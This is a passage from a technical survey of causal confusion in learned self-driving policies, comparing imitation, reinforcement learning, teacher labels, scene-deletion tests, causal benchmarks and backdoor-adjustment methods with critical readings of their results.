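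They then replaced the planner in a real self-driving car with the network. Videos show the car stopping at stop signs, turning, and driving for long stretches without leaving its path. These tests show that imitation with edited recordings can control a real car, but not how reliably, because no failure counts were published. They considered the network not yet fully competitive with conventional planners.

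### Adding a reward to imitation

Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, trained policies in simulations built from more than 100,000 miles of driving by Waymo vehicles in San Francisco. They split the recordings into ten-second segments and used 6.4 million of them for training. The policies received the positions of other vehicles, the road layout and the state of the traffic lights, so the study did not test perception. Other road users in the simulations followed their recorded movements.

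Their method, BC-SAC, adds reinforcement learning to behaviour cloning. Simplified, it maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\Big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{recordings}}\big[\log \pi(a \mid s)\big]$$

The first term is the total reward when the policy drives, with later rewards counting slightly less. The second is high when the policy assigns a high probability to the human's recorded actions. Both terms guide the policy in situations the recordings cover. Elsewhere only the reward does, and it penalises nothing except coming within a metre of another vehicle or the edge of the road.

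For this comparison, the study trains four methods on the 10% of segments most likely to lead to a collision. A failure is any collision or departure from the road. Route progress is the distance covered relative to the human driver's distance.

| Method | Practises in simulation | Uses a reward for safety | Failures, hardest 1% | Failures, all segments | Route progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
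| Behaviour cloning | No | No | 5.8% | 3.6% | 98% |
| MGAIL, closed-loop imitation | Yes | No | 4.2% | 2.5% | 97% |
| SAC, reinforcement learning alone | Yes | Yes | 4.3% | 5.6% | 71% |
| BC-SAC | Yes | Yes | 2.6% | 2.8% | 88% |

MGAIL trains a policy on its own driving in simulation to make it resemble human driving, with no reward for safety. On the hardest segments, it achieved about half of BC-SAC's improvement over behaviour cloning. On the full test set, it had the fewest failures, though its lead over BC-SAC was within the variation between training runs. Training on the policy's own driving therefore seems to account for much of the gain, while the safety reward seems to help mainly in dangerous situations. This split is only approximate because MGAIL and BC-SAC are different algorithms.

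A policy can exploit this reward by driving slowly or stopping, which avoids penalties, because the reward does not include progress. The route progress column shows that the policy trained by reward alone covered only 71% of the human's distance. A car stuck at a green light would be penalised only if it stood too close to something. The imitation term partly prevents this behaviour. Lu and colleagues also found that a small reward for progress made the car cover much more distance without a major loss of safety, while a large one made it less safe.

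"Imitation Is Not Enough" argues that training a policy on its own simulated driving makes it less vulnerable to spurious correlations, but the paper does not test this by changing a cue. The results are also distorted because the other vehicles replay recorded movements and cannot react to the car. Of 40 sampled failures of the paper's BC-SAC policy, 15 happened because the car had left the human driver's path and a replayed vehicle drove into it.

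### DriveZero: a teacher that practises and a student that does not

Reinforcement learning needs so many attempts that rendering camera images for all of them takes a great deal of computation. DriveZero, by a team at the carmaker Xiaomi EV, therefore uses two policies. The first, DriveRL, receives exact information about the scene and learns by trial and error in simulated worlds that start from 922,703 recorded nuPlan scenes. Training ran 196,608 worlds at a time on 96 GPUs for about 21 hours. That is about 52 billion steps if every update used one full drive from every world. DriveRL then serves as the teacher for the second policy, a camera-based planner.

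DriveRL averaged 93.0 across six nuPlan closed-loop tests and outscored a replay of the human's drive on each. The planner that learns from DriveRL, though, is still trained in open loop on situations that human drivers reached. It learns to predict the path DriveRL would take from each of about 100,000 recorded scenes and never drives during training.

| Planner's training targets | NAVSIM v1 score |
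|---|---|
| The human's path | 93.9 |
| DriveRL's path | 93.6 |
| DriveRL's paths, including paths to other destinations | 94.4 |

Replacing the human with a teacher that had practised did not improve the score on this test. The improvement came from querying the teacher for the actions it would take if the car were going somewhere else, which a recording doesn't contain. These differences are small, and a planner that used memories instead of camera input scored 91.1 on the same benchmark.

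The full-size planner reached 95.3 after the Xiaomi team added 237,000 simulated scenes, slightly above the human's 94.8. In HUGSIM, where the model actually controls the car, it scored 46.6, compared with 38.1 for a version of DrivoR that learned from human driving and also used the additional scenes. The two models have different image networks, so the difference cannot be attributed to the teacher alone.

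A teacher could still reduce inertia without training the student on its own driving. The Xiaomi team shows scenes in which the human hesitates or stays stopped on a clear road and the planner sets off. If DriveRL's path also has the car set off in such scenes, the label no longer pairs low speed with staying slow. But the planner gets no examples of the situations that its own mistakes create.

### Practice, better labels or more data

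Da Col, Igl and colleagues (2026) compared these possible sources of improvement more directly in *OPTED*. They further trained the planning part of two camera-based models that had learned from recordings, LTFv6 and VaVAM, on 1,669 scenes in AlpaSim. Every method made two passes through the scenes. One learned from the human's recorded driving. Another let the model drive but guided it back whenever its plan strayed more than 3 metres from the human's path. OPTED let the model drive freely and took its labels from a teacher that, like DriveRL, had learned by trial and error from exact scene information.

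The scores, out of 100, come from 441 other scenes. The car scores zero on a scene if it causes a collision, leaves the road or strays too far from the human's path.

| Further training | LTFv6 score | LTFv6 open-loop error | VaVAM score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.5 ± 0.1 | 4.34 m | 3.9 ± 0.2 |
| Human's recorded driving | 12.8 ± 2.1 | 0.60 m | 25.2 ± 1.1 |
| Own driving, guided back to the human's path | 32.9 ± 3.2 | 0.75 m | 30.7 ± 4.2 |
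| Own driving, labels from the teacher | 41.8 ± 0.4 | 1.67 m | 37.1 ± 2.1 |

Most of VaVAM's gain came from training on recordings of the new scenes, which adapted it to the simulator's images and to faster roads. Training LTFv6 on the same recordings cut its prediction error by 86% but halved its driving score. Letting LTFv6 drive during training raised the score by 20 points over training on recordings, even without a teacher. The teacher method added another 9 points for LTFv6 and 6 for VaVAM, but it changed both the labels and how freely the model drove, so these gains are not purely the effect of better labels.

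LTFv6 receives the car's speed and acceleration, while VaVAM does not receive speed. Copying could therefore explain why only LTFv6 drove worse after training on more recordings. Da Col and colleagues did not test this, and the models differ in many other ways.

Training on the policy's own driving also takes more compute than another pass through recordings. Training VaVAM this way took 17 hours on eight GPUs, nearly all of it spent rendering images and running the model. Training the teacher took another 30 hours on one smaller GPU, though the same teacher can be used to train any number of students. Alpamayo 1.5, a far larger model trained on much more data, scored 55.2 without this extra training, so there are other ways to reach a higher score.

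### Who supplies the labels

Providing the labels that DAgger needs quickly becomes a lot of work for human experts. In *HG-DAgger* (2018), tested in simulation and on a physical car, the expert took control by turning the steering wheel and handed it back by pressing a button. Each of five rounds required another 2,000 labels, even though the task was simply to pass stationary cars on a two-lane road.

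Recordings can supply some labels without further annotation. The method in *Rectify, Don't Regret* (2026), which predicts the paths of road users, lets the model drift from the recorded path and trains it towards what the human did next. This is the right correction for a car stuck at a green light, because the human had already driven off. It works less well further from the human's path, where heading for the recorded position might mean driving through another vehicle.

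A trained teacher can label millions of situations, but a teacher with a higher driving score does not always produce better students. In a simulator without images, Da Col and colleagues compared their teacher, which had no memory of earlier steps, with two that did. The two with memory completed more scenes safely, scoring about 97 against 93, but their students drove only 1.8 and 2.1 km between infractions, compared with 2.9 km for students of the teacher without memory. The students received only the current situation, so they could not reproduce decisions that depended on the teacher's memory.

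A reward can also distort driving style. One of the teachers with memory received a positive reward only if it reached its goal in time, which favoured fast driving, and its acceleration was far jerkier than a human's. Its student learned the same style.

A student needs far fewer practice drives when it has a teacher. One that learned from the teacher's labels reached 95% of the teacher's score after 6,800 drives. An identical student that learned directly from rewards needed 6.2 million to reach that level, though it finished slightly ahead, at 93.9 against 93.0. Training the teacher took 22 million drives, but none needed camera images.

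### Shortcuts that the simulator creates

Training in simulation removes a misleading cue only if the simulator doesn't add another. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan and colleagues, 2025) describes one such added cue from work at comma.ai, the company behind openpilot. The team's first simulator took a real camera image and redrew it from wherever the policy had moved the car. The cue was the smears and gaps in the redrawn image, which grew with the distance from the original position.

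If the policy drifts a metre to the right, the correct label is to steer left, and the smears in the simulated image show both the drift and its direction. The policy learned to predict the correct action from the smears, so it could appear to recover well in the simulator without learning to judge its position from the lane markings. Real camera images have no smears, so the policy can't use this shortcut on the road. Training on the policy's own driving creates the shortcut, because the smears appear only once the car has left the path the human drove.

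Goff and colleagues also built a world model, a network that generates each new image from earlier images and the car's movement. The model also receives images of where the human driver ended up a few seconds later, which it uses to produce labels that lead the car back there, without an expert. In one of their examples, a generated traffic light turns green to fit the recorded future. They do not test whether the model, having learned that cars set off when lights are green, could also turn a light green because the policy has started to move. If so, training would never penalise the policy for ignoring a red light.

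Da Col and colleagues reduced the risk of learning from such flaws by freezing the image-processing part of their models and training only the planner. This training can still fail if the frozen image features reveal that the car is off course.

### Evidence from vehicles on the road

Companies use these methods in real vehicles. Goff and colleagues trained policies in both of their simulators and deployed them in a driver-assistance system. The Xiaomi team reports that DriveRL, which also controlled some of the surrounding vehicles during training, has driven a small fleet of cars in real traffic. The published demonstration shows a crowded city road but includes no failure counts. It also tests the teacher rather than the camera-based planner, and the teacher gets its information from separate detection and mapping systems.

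Waymo has driven more than 200 million driverless miles, by far the most of these companies. In August 2026 it called large-scale closed-loop simulation critical, because traffic that reacts to the car makes reinforcement learning possible. It also described an automated critic that reviews millions of road miles a week and tens of billions of simulated miles for unsafe, illegal or uncomfortable driving. This is Waymo's own account, and it includes no comparison between policies trained with and without their own driving. Waymo's cars also rely on laser scanners, radar, detailed maps and a separate safety check, so their safety record is not enough to isolate the effect of that training.

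Reports of driverless cars that stop and fail to restart are useful evidence of inertia only if investigators document the cause, because a perception error or a safety rule can also keep a car stationary.

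## Tests of whether models respond to the right parts of the scene

A policy's driving can improve with practice without revealing which parts of the scene the policy responds to. Researchers test this by changing or removing one element and comparing the model's output before and after. If the output changes, the model is sensitive to that element, but the sensitivity may be appropriate. For example, a car should plan a different path when a pedestrian is removed from a crossing, and it may be right to slow down for a parked van because a child could step out from behind it. Researchers therefore have to decide which elements should matter before they can call a response wrong.

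### Deleting road users that people judged irrelevant

*Causal Agents* (Roelofs, Sun and colleagues, 2022) used human labellers to decide which road users mattered in the validation scenes of the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of recorded drives for training and testing models that forecast traffic. Five labellers watched each 20-second scene and marked every vehicle, cyclist and pedestrian that influenced the recording car at any point. Labellers who were unsure had to mark the road user, and one vote out of five was enough to class it as causal, because deleting a road user who mattered would have spoiled the test. Labellers did not have to mark indirect influences, so in a queue of five cars they needed to mark only the one directly ahead.

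On average, 13% of the road users in a scene counted as causal. Of these, 24% had only one vote, so people often disagree about what affects a driver.

The researchers then deleted road users from the scenes and ran forecasting models trained on ordinary data. Each model predicts six possible paths for the recording car, and its error is the average distance between the recorded path and the closest of the six. Deletions raise the error in some scenes and lower it in others, so the study also reports the average absolute change per scene. The table shows the results of deleting every non-causal road user.

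| Model | Error before | Error after | Average change per scene | Change relative to the error before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPath++ | 0.376 m | 0.395 m | 0.141 m | 37.5% |
| Scene Transformer | 0.250 m | 0.265 m | 0.067 m | 26.8% |
| Wayformer | 0.393 m | 0.406 m | 0.101 m | 25.7% |

The error of three versions trained to forecast every road user changed by 25–35%. It hardly changed in most scenes, but in some it changed by more than a metre, and occasionally by as much as eight metres. In one example, the model no longer predicted the right turn that the car made.

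These percentages understate how well the models distinguish causal from non-causal road users, because the deletions removed about seven-eighths of the traffic. When Roelofs and colleagues deleted only as many non-causal road users as there were causal ones, the error changed by an average of 0.051 metres across models. Deleting the causal ones changed it by 0.145 metres, nearly three times as much.

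Roelofs and colleagues suggest several reasons for the remaining sensitivity. The models may have overfitted to accidental patterns, such as the number of cars in a distant car park. They may use other vehicles to infer where the road goes, even though they receive a map. But nearly empty streets may be rare in the training data, in which case the deletions cause an ordinary distribution shift.

Training with deletions made the forecasts slightly less sensitive. Randomly removing stationary road users, which needs no causal labels, cut the change per scene from 0.226 to 0.183 metres in one version of MultiPath++ and improved its ordinary forecasts. Removing road users that people had labelled non-causal cut the change from 0.150 to 0.138 metres in another version. The two experiments had different starting points, so their gains are not directly comparable, but nothing in them suggests the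 causal labels were necessary. Adding more training data also made the forecasts less sensitive.

In all of this work, the models forecast where the recording car will go, but their predictions never steer it. A forecasting model can also make good use of a cue that has no effect on the driver. For example, a car braking two lanes away may reveal that the traffic ahead is slowing.

Schofield, Elmahgiubi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Simulation*, used the same labels to test TrafficBots V1.5, a learned traffic simulator that could be used to train policies. They made the policy's car repeat its recorded drive and checked whether the simulated traffic still behaved realistically. In one scene the car stops at a yellow light and the simulated vehicle behind drives into it, so a policy training there would be penalised for stopping. The realism score shifted by an average of 0.042 for causal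 road users and 0.025 for those that the standard benchmark evaluates. In a quarter of 4,393 scenarios, realism fell by more than 0.05, the gap between this simulator and the best one on the leaderboard. A policy trained in such a simulator can therefore learn false lessons about the effects of its own actions. As a remedy, Schofield and colleagues propose making some road users follow their recorded paths during the simulator's training.

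### CADET's audit and repair

Human labels are expensive, and an engineer checking a finished planner on new roads has none. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CADET*, replace them with a formula based on the geometry of the scene. Their method works on planners that represent each detected object as a separate internal vector, and it needs no retraining:

1. Blank one object's vector, recompute the planned path and measure how far it moves. Dividing by the largest such shift in the scene gives the object's influence, $I$, between 0 and 1.
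2. Calculate the object's physical relevance, $\rho = c \cdot \max(\pi, \tau) \cdot \omega$. Here $c$ is the detector's confidence, $\pi$ is how far the object or its expected movement overlaps the car's corridor, $\tau$ rises as a collision gets closer, and $\omega$ gives extra weight to pedestrians and cyclists.
3. Calculate $I(1-\rho)$ and flag the object if the result is above 0.5. Never flag an object with a relevance of 0.6 or more.
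4. To repair the plan, blank all the flagged objects and compute the path again.

The full score also includes a factor for influence that varies with weather or location, which the single-frame audit cannot estimate. Suppose a roadside letterbox has an influence of 0.84 and a relevance of 0.06. Its score is 0.84 × (1 − 0.06), or 0.79, so the audit flags it. The audit exempts a vehicle ahead with an influence of 0.76 and a relevance of 0.78.

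Guo and colleagues first tested the formula on 400 artificial scenes with a hand-written planner that brakes for letterboxes and, in sunny weather, for billboards. The audit found 89% of the shortcuts, and 95% of the objects it flagged were shortcuts. Only 34% of the objects flagged by influence alone were shortcuts, because that method also flagged vehicles the planner should respond to. The test favours the formula, however, because most of the planted shortcuts stand beside the road, where the formula gives low relevance.

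They then audited SparseDrive, a trained camera-based planner, on 81 frames from nuScenes. Relevant road users influenced the path 9.5 times as much as irrelevant ones. But the most influential irrelevant object in each frame caused an average relative change in the path of 0.048, about the same as a typical relevant road user (0.046). Guo and colleagues take this as a sign that the planner sometimes relies severely on irrelevant objects. This exaggerates the problem because it compares the largest of roughly 40 values per frame with an average.

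The repair's benefit on these real frames is doubtful. It raised a stability score from 0.887 to 0.896, but open-loop error also rose from 0.89 to 0.96 metres and predicted collisions from zero to 0.08%. Guo and colleagues argue that open-loop error cannot measure causal reliance. Their argument fits the earlier nuScenes results, but a repair that removed useful information could produce the same figures. The stability score is also partly circular, because it measures how much the path moves when the low-relevance objects disappear, and the repair has already removed some of them.

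Guo and colleagues show this circularity themselves. In the artificial scenes, blanking every low-relevance object scores a perfect 1.00 by construction, so they devised a fairer test that adds a new irrelevant object and checks whether the path moves. The repair raised stability on that test from 0.82 to 0.97. They did not run the test on the real frames or drive a repaired planner in closed loop.

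The formula can also give important objects too little relevance. If the detector is only 30% confident about a half-hidden pedestrian directly in the car's way, the pedestrian's relevance is about 0.3 unless the extra weight for pedestrians is large. If the planner reacts strongly, with an influence of 1, the score is about 0.7 and the repair deletes the pedestrian. Someone standing still at the kerb gets a relevance near zero, although a careful driver might slow down.

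### Active, dormant and distractor elements in CausalDriveBench

*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) adds a category, *dormant*, for parts of the scene that do not affect the car now but soon could. In its example, a car drives through a junction on a green light, with a pedestrian by the crossing and a parked car on the right. The light is *active* because removing it from the past two seconds would change the car's speed, acceleration or heading. The pedestrian is dormant because one realistic movement within half a second, such as stepping into the road, would make them active. The parked car is a *distractor* because it is visible but neither active nor dormant.

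The benchmark covers 850 scenes from nuScenes. Each has a scene graph recording which elements affect the car and one another, and the correct answers to the questions come from this graph. The questions have four levels, three of which follow the computer scientist Judea Pearl's hierarchy of causal reasoning. Chembu and colleagues added a discovery level below them.

| Level | A typical question | Average score of 13 models |
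|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Which visible element is constraining the car? | 48.2% |
| Association | What tends to be present when the car drives on? | 44.4% |
| Intervention | What would change if the light turned red? | 60.2% |
| Counterfactual | The car drove on. Would it have done so if the light had been red? | 55.5% |

The low association score comes mainly from one type of question, in which the car has two independent reasons for its behaviour and learning of one makes the other less necessary to explain it. Of the benchmark's 7,285 questions, 47% concern distractors, 33% active elements and 20% dormant elements.

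It also has 1,000 reference paths showing how the car might drive if the scene were different. A language model with planning tools produced them, and the researchers discarded another 177 in which the car hit something or left the road.

A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, also drafted the scene graphs. Human reviewers changed 46% of the 3,189 valid drafts, and 90% of their edits altered an element's causal status, most often from a cause to a distractor. A later check of 365 finished questions found an error rate of only 0.8%, but reviewers who start from a draft may accept judgements they would not have made on their own.

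### How the 13 models scored

Chembu and colleagues tested ten driving models that produce both text and paths, and three general vision-language models. The table shows nine of them. The last column gives the distance between each model's path and the reference path when the prompt describes a change to the scene.

| Model | Type | Questions answered correctly | Path error, recorded scene | Path error, changed scene |
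|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-Reason-2 | General | 70.6% | 1.79 m | 3.46 m |
| ImpromptuVLA | Driving | 69.3% | 1.27 m | 5.69 m |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | General | 66.0% | 3.68 m | 5.76 m |
| OpenREAD | Driving | 63.8% | 3.97 m | 4.34 m |
| ORION | Driving | 57.3% | 8.10 m | 7.88 m |
| UniDrive-VLA | Driving | 54.9% | 0.68 m | 2.90 m |
| WiseAD | Driving | 39.4% | 2.91 m | 1.97 m |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | Driving | 36.9% | 1.31 m | 2.70 m |
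| OmniDrive | Driving | 24.1% | 5.39 m | 4.51 m |

Random guessing would score 45.8%, because most questions are yes-or-no and the rest have four options. WiseAD, Alpamayo-1.5, SimLingo and OmniDrive scored below that. The scoring program counted answers it could not read as wrong, so some of these low scores may reflect badly formatted answers rather than mistakes about causes.

A model's tendency to give the same answer can also distort its score. ORION correctly answered 78% of the questions about distractors but only 30% of those about active elements, as would be expected if it tended to answer that elements don't matter. Its written explanations scored 0.19 out of 2.

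Training for driving appears to weaken causal question-answering. Chembu and colleagues compared four driving models with the general models they were built on, and found losses of 2.3 to 33.7 percentage points. OpenREAD and UniDrive-VLA were both built on Qwen3-VL-8B, but OpenREAD lost 2 points and UniDrive-VLA lost 11. Chembu and colleagues attribute the whole difference to training rewards, arguing that a model loses more when the reward ties its reasoning to recorded paths than when the reward grades its answers separately. This is plausible, but four pairs are too few to establish it, and the models differ in other ways.

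Alpamayo-1.5 had the largest loss, even though Nvidia trained it to write down causes before planning a path. It may have lost the ability to answer unfamiliar questions while keeping what it needs for driving.

Across the 13 models, the correlation between question accuracy and path error in the recorded scenes was −0.1, and Chembu and colleagues conclude that language and planning are decoupled. But with so few models, the 95% interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.5, so a moderate relationship could still exist. The individual cases are more persuasive. UniDrive-VLA planned the most accurate paths but came seventh on the questions, so accurate paths do not require good answers.

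The changed-scene results are harder to interpret because only the text prompt changes. For example, the prompt may describe a red light while the camera images still show a green one. A model that keeps its original path may have failed to register the change, or it may be relying on the camera images, which is usually right when driving. Some models kept their path, while others swerved wildly or stopped. WiseAD was the only model whose error fell because it adjusted its path in proportion to the change.

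### Counterfactual explanations and a bias towards stopping

Some developers train models to reason about counterfactuals before choosing an action, hoping this will make them attend to causes. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (Oh and Lee, 2026) tested this idea on five small vision-language models using accident videos. Each model described what happened, then chose whether to stop, slow down or keep going. One version also learned to explain, before choosing, how the accident could have been avoided.

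The counterfactual step made the models more cautious. Qwen2.5-VL-3B stopped in 46% of the cases that required it, up from 22% without the step. Its accuracy fell from 59% to 45% in cases where it should have kept going. On ordinary videos with no accident, it wrongly stopped or slowed down 69% of the time, compared with 25% without the step. Reinforcement learning did not remove this bias.

Oh and Lee then masked parts of the video. People changed their decisions mainly when the mask hid the cause of the accident. Qwen with counterfactual training changed its decision in 52% of cases when the mask hid the cause, 55% when it hid an irrelevant object, and 52% when it hid a patch of background. Without that training, all three figures were about 46%.

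These results give no evidence that counterfactual training helped the model recognise causes. The model may still have recognised some, but its output changes half the time when some of the background is removed, so it is too unstable for this test to detect a selective response.

The bias also appeared in planned paths. Oh and Lee trained another two models to predict paths on nuScenes, one of them with counterfactual data from OmniDrive. In scenes where the human driver moved at least half a metre sideways, the model trained without counterfactual data planned to move that far 19% of the time, compared with 6% for the model trained with it. Since most nuScenes driving is straight, predicting fewer turns can lower the average error. Oh and Lee suggest that this may explain some of the gains others have credited to counterfactual reasoning.

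### Whether a stated reason affects the path

A driving model may write "slow down for the pedestrian" and then slow down without the sentence having affected its path. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey, notes that some models generate the text and the path separately from the same visual features. The explanation can then be a rationalisation. Even when the planner takes the text as input, the text may not affect the path.

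In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) found that a driving model's score barely depended on its written explanation or the camera images. They trained vision-language models on about 50,000 nuPlan samples to write an explanation and then plan a path. The main model scored 92.4 out of 100 in closed loop, and an otherwise similar model that wrote no explanation scored 92.6. When the researchers replaced the decision in the main model's text with a contradictory one from another scene, it still scored 92.2. Removing the camera images also made no difference, but a model trained without the car's motion and route information scored only 79.2.

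They also mirrored the sideways part of the car's past motion, so that a drift to the left became a drift to the right. In every sample they inspected, the model described the correct manoeuvre but showed copycat behaviour by planning a path in the opposite direction.

The way Song and colleagues made their training data may have contributed. They gave GPT-4.1 the human driver's path and had it explain that path, so the explanations were rationalisations. The car's past motion also gave the trained model an easier way to predict the path.

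Nvidia's Alpamayo models write a one-sentence "chain of causation", such as stopping to yield to a pedestrian, and then generate a path from the sentence and the scene. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the text affects the path in two Alpamayo models and two others. The researchers edited each model's own text, left the images unchanged and measured how far the path moved. Because any rewording can shift a path slightly, they subtracted the shift caused by a paraphrase that kept the meaning. The figures are average shifts in metres, and the last column shows the effect of blanking the cameras for comparison.

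| Model | Text deleted | Decision rewritten | Decision from another scene | Decision negated | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORION | 0.18 | −0.02 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 2.41 |
| AutoVLA | 0.67 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 2.58 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.01 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 3.28 |

For ORION and AutoVLA, deleting the text had more effect than changing its meaning (ORION's figures come from a different set of scenes). For Alpamayo-1.5, deletion did almost nothing, but every change of meaning moved the path by about half a metre or more. Its stated reason therefore affects its path, though by less than a fifth as much as blanking the cameras.

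A moderate effect may be desirable, because the edited sentences falsely described scenes that were still in the model's visual input, and a car that followed those sentences completely would be dangerous.

When Chembu and colleagues gave Alpamayo-1.5 contradictory explanations, its path did not change at all, unlike in the tests by Manalu and colleagues. The result from Manalu and colleagues is more reliable because they used 349 scenes and repeated each test with three random seeds, whereas Chembu and colleagues used only one scene.

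The two Alpamayo models share an architecture. According to Manalu and colleagues, Alpamayo-R1 had only supervised training, while Alpamayo-1.5 also had reinforcement learning. This difference may be why Alpamayo-1.5 responds more consistently to the meaning of its text, but comparing one pair of models is not enough to confirm it.

Other evidence is only correlational. *Lost in Fog* (Priyadershi and Frtunikj, 2026) tested Alpamayo-R1 on 1,996 clips with eight types of sensor corruption. When the corruption changed the model's written explanation, its path moved by 21.8 metres on average, compared with 4.1 metres when the explanation stayed the same. A changed explanation could therefore warn that something is wrong, but it may not have caused the change in path, because severe corruption could alter both.

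Manalu and colleagues also checked whether unedited models go in the direction they state. AutoVLA did so in 187 of 202 scenes on one dataset and 66 of 74 on another. Alpamayo-1.5 did so in 71 of 155 and Alpamayo-R1 in 59 of 121, no better than chance. The test may be unfair to the Alpamayo models. It compares the stated direction with the side where the planned path ends, but *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) notes that written reasoning often describes movement relative to the scene, while the path is a list of coordinates. For example, a car that moves slightly left within its lane on a road that bends right will still end up on the right.

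In the last experiment, Manalu and colleagues used an image editor to remove the object given as the reason in a model's explanation. The new explanations never mentioned the missing object, so the text did respond to the images, but the planned path did not always change to match the text. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5 had planned to nudge right around a stopped truck. With the truck removed, its explanation changed to nudging left because of another vehicle, but its planned path stayed almost the same.

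## Driving policies with explicit causal models

Some researchers specify in advance which variables cause which, and build that structure into the policy or its training. Testing whether this improves generalisation requires comparing the policy with an otherwise identical one that lacks the causal structure, and few papers do this.

### The Causal Imitative Model

Samsami and colleagues built the policy in *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* (CIM) to stop cars in CARLA from getting stuck and from hitting other vehicles. They assume that a scene contains many separate factors, and that only a few of them cause the expert's next speed. The method works like this:

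1. A β-VAE, the kind of compression network that de Haan and colleagues used on Atari images, turns an overhead drawing of the surrounding vehicles into 128 numbers.
2. A statistical test keeps the numbers that are *Granger causes* of the car's speed, meaning that their past values make forecasts of its speed more accurate. Two of the 128 pass.
3. A small network predicts the next speed from the last three values of those two numbers.
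4. An existing imitation model called DIM plans the path, and a controller accelerates or brakes towards the predicted speed.

The researchers varied the two numbers and redrew the scene. Changing one number mainly moved the cars in front and behind, and changing the other affected how many cars were ahead.

They trained in Town01 and tested on 100 tasks there and 100 in Town02. The table gives the percentage of tasks that failed.

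| Policy | Stuck, Town01 | Collision, Town01 | Stuck, Town02 | Collision, Town02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIM alone | 40 | 25 | 30 | 44 |
| CIM | 6 | 14 | 7 | 31 |
| CIM with all 128 numbers | 4 | 18 | 4 | 38 |

The Causal Imitative Model (CIM) did far better than the Deep Imitative Model (DIM), but so did a version of CIM without causal selection. Adding causal selection lowered the total failure rate from 22% to 20% in Town01 and from 42% to 38% in Town02, and these small differences could easily be due to chance.

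The selection may help more when data are scarce, plausibly because a network with two inputs has less to relearn. After both versions had trained on another 100 samples from Town03, CIM failed on 29% of tasks, compared with 38% for the version with all 128 numbers. But if Town03 also had 100 tasks, the gap is about 1.4 standard errors. Nobody checked whether two numbers chosen by simple correlation would have done as well.

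Neither version of CIM gives its speed network the car's current speed, so the network cannot learn from the speedometer that a stopped car stays stopped. This probably accounts for most of the improvement over DIM.

A Granger test also measures prediction rather than the effect of an intervention. De Haan's brake indicator might well pass it, because a lit indicator helps to predict that the car will soon be slower. The test identifies true causes only if the data include everything that might influence the car's speed, and CIM's drawing leaves out traffic lights. Samsami and colleagues argue that this hardly matters in busy towns, where there is usually another car in front near a light. Still, the policy is meant to cure inertia, and it gets no signal when a light turns green.

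### Backdoor adjustment

Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CausalVAD*, make a more ambitious attempt, based on a formula from causal inference. They modify VAD-tiny, a small version of the camera-based planner VAD. In their graph, the representation of the scene, $S$, affects the plan, $Y$, but a hidden driving context, $Z$, affects both. The link $S \leftarrow Z \rightarrow Y$ is called a *backdoor path*, because it makes $S$ and $Y$ correlate even where $S$ has no effect on $Y$. The *backdoor adjustment* formula removes that contribution:

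$$P(Y \mid do(S=s)) = \sum_z P(Y \mid S=s, Z=z)\,P(Z=z)$$

In one of their examples, other cars brake mostly at junctions, so a planner learns to slow down for junctions. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 500 recorded frames come from busy streets and 500 from quiet ones. A junction is ahead in 400 of the busy frames and 100 of the quiet ones. Drivers slow down in 70% of the busy frames and 10% of the quiet ones, and these rates are the same with or without a junction ahead.

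Drivers therefore slow down in 280 + 10 = 290 of the 500 frames with a junction, or 58%. Without a junction, they slow down in 70 + 40 = 110 of 500 frames, or 22%. A network that learned these figures would treat the junction as a strong reason to brake. The formula instead weights busy and quiet streets by how common they are overall. This gives 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 40% with or without a junction, which correctly shows that the junction has no effect.

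The answer is right only if the contexts block every backdoor path between $S$ and $Y$, are not effects of $S$, and each occur with every value of $S$. If the recordings contained no quiet junctions, for example, the formula would need a probability that nobody had measured.

Even a correct adjustment may not suit a planner. A policy that followed the adjusted figure would slow down 40% of the time on both busy and quiet streets, whereas a good driver distinguishes between them. If the cameras show how busy the street is, the policy should use that information instead of averaging over it. Spencer and colleagues object to the causal account for the same reason.

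### How CausalVAD applies the formula

The recordings do not label driving contexts, so Tang and colleagues construct substitutes for them:

1. They run a trained VAD model over the training data and collect its internal vectors for objects, map elements and the motion of other road users.
2. A standard clustering algorithm sorts the object vectors into 10 groups, the map vectors into three and the motion vectors into six. The average of each group stands for one context.
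3. They train a new model from scratch, with extra modules that estimate the influence of these contexts and subtract it.

One kind of module corrects the scores with which the model classifies objects and map elements. It is meant to stop the model from recognising a pedestrian by the pushchair nearby, for instance. The other kind corrects the vectors before they reach the forecasting and planning stages:

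$$S_{\text{clean}} = S - G \odot C$$

Here $C$ is a mixture of the context vectors that most resemble $S$, and $G$ is a learned gate, with values between 0 and 1, that sets how much of the mixture to subtract. The training loss is the same as VAD's.

### Whether the clusters are confounders

This procedure does not ensure that the clusters meet the conditions for adjustment. The clusters come from the model's representation of the scene, so they summarise $S$ and similar variables and are not independent measurements of something that caused those variables. Tang and colleagues chose the number of clusters to match the 10 object classes, three map classes and six predicted motions used with nuScenes. A cluster might therefore represent "pedestrian crossing", which a planner should take into account.

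The modules also differ from the formula in that they weight each context by its resemblance to the current scene instead of its overall frequency, $P(z)$. Their weighting is closer to $P(z \mid s)$, which produced the misleading 58% in the junction example.

The derivation also has a gap. It approximates $P(Y \mid do(S))$ as a causal part plus the average effect of context, then describes an ordinary network's output as the same sum. By that reasoning, the ordinary network already approximates $P(Y \mid do(S))$, and subtracting the context effect makes the estimate worse.

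Guo and colleagues, who developed the CADET audit, object that CausalVAD and similar methods rely only on the learned features to identify confounders. They argue that if a misleading cue accompanies braking throughout the training data, no method can distinguish it from a cause using those data alone.

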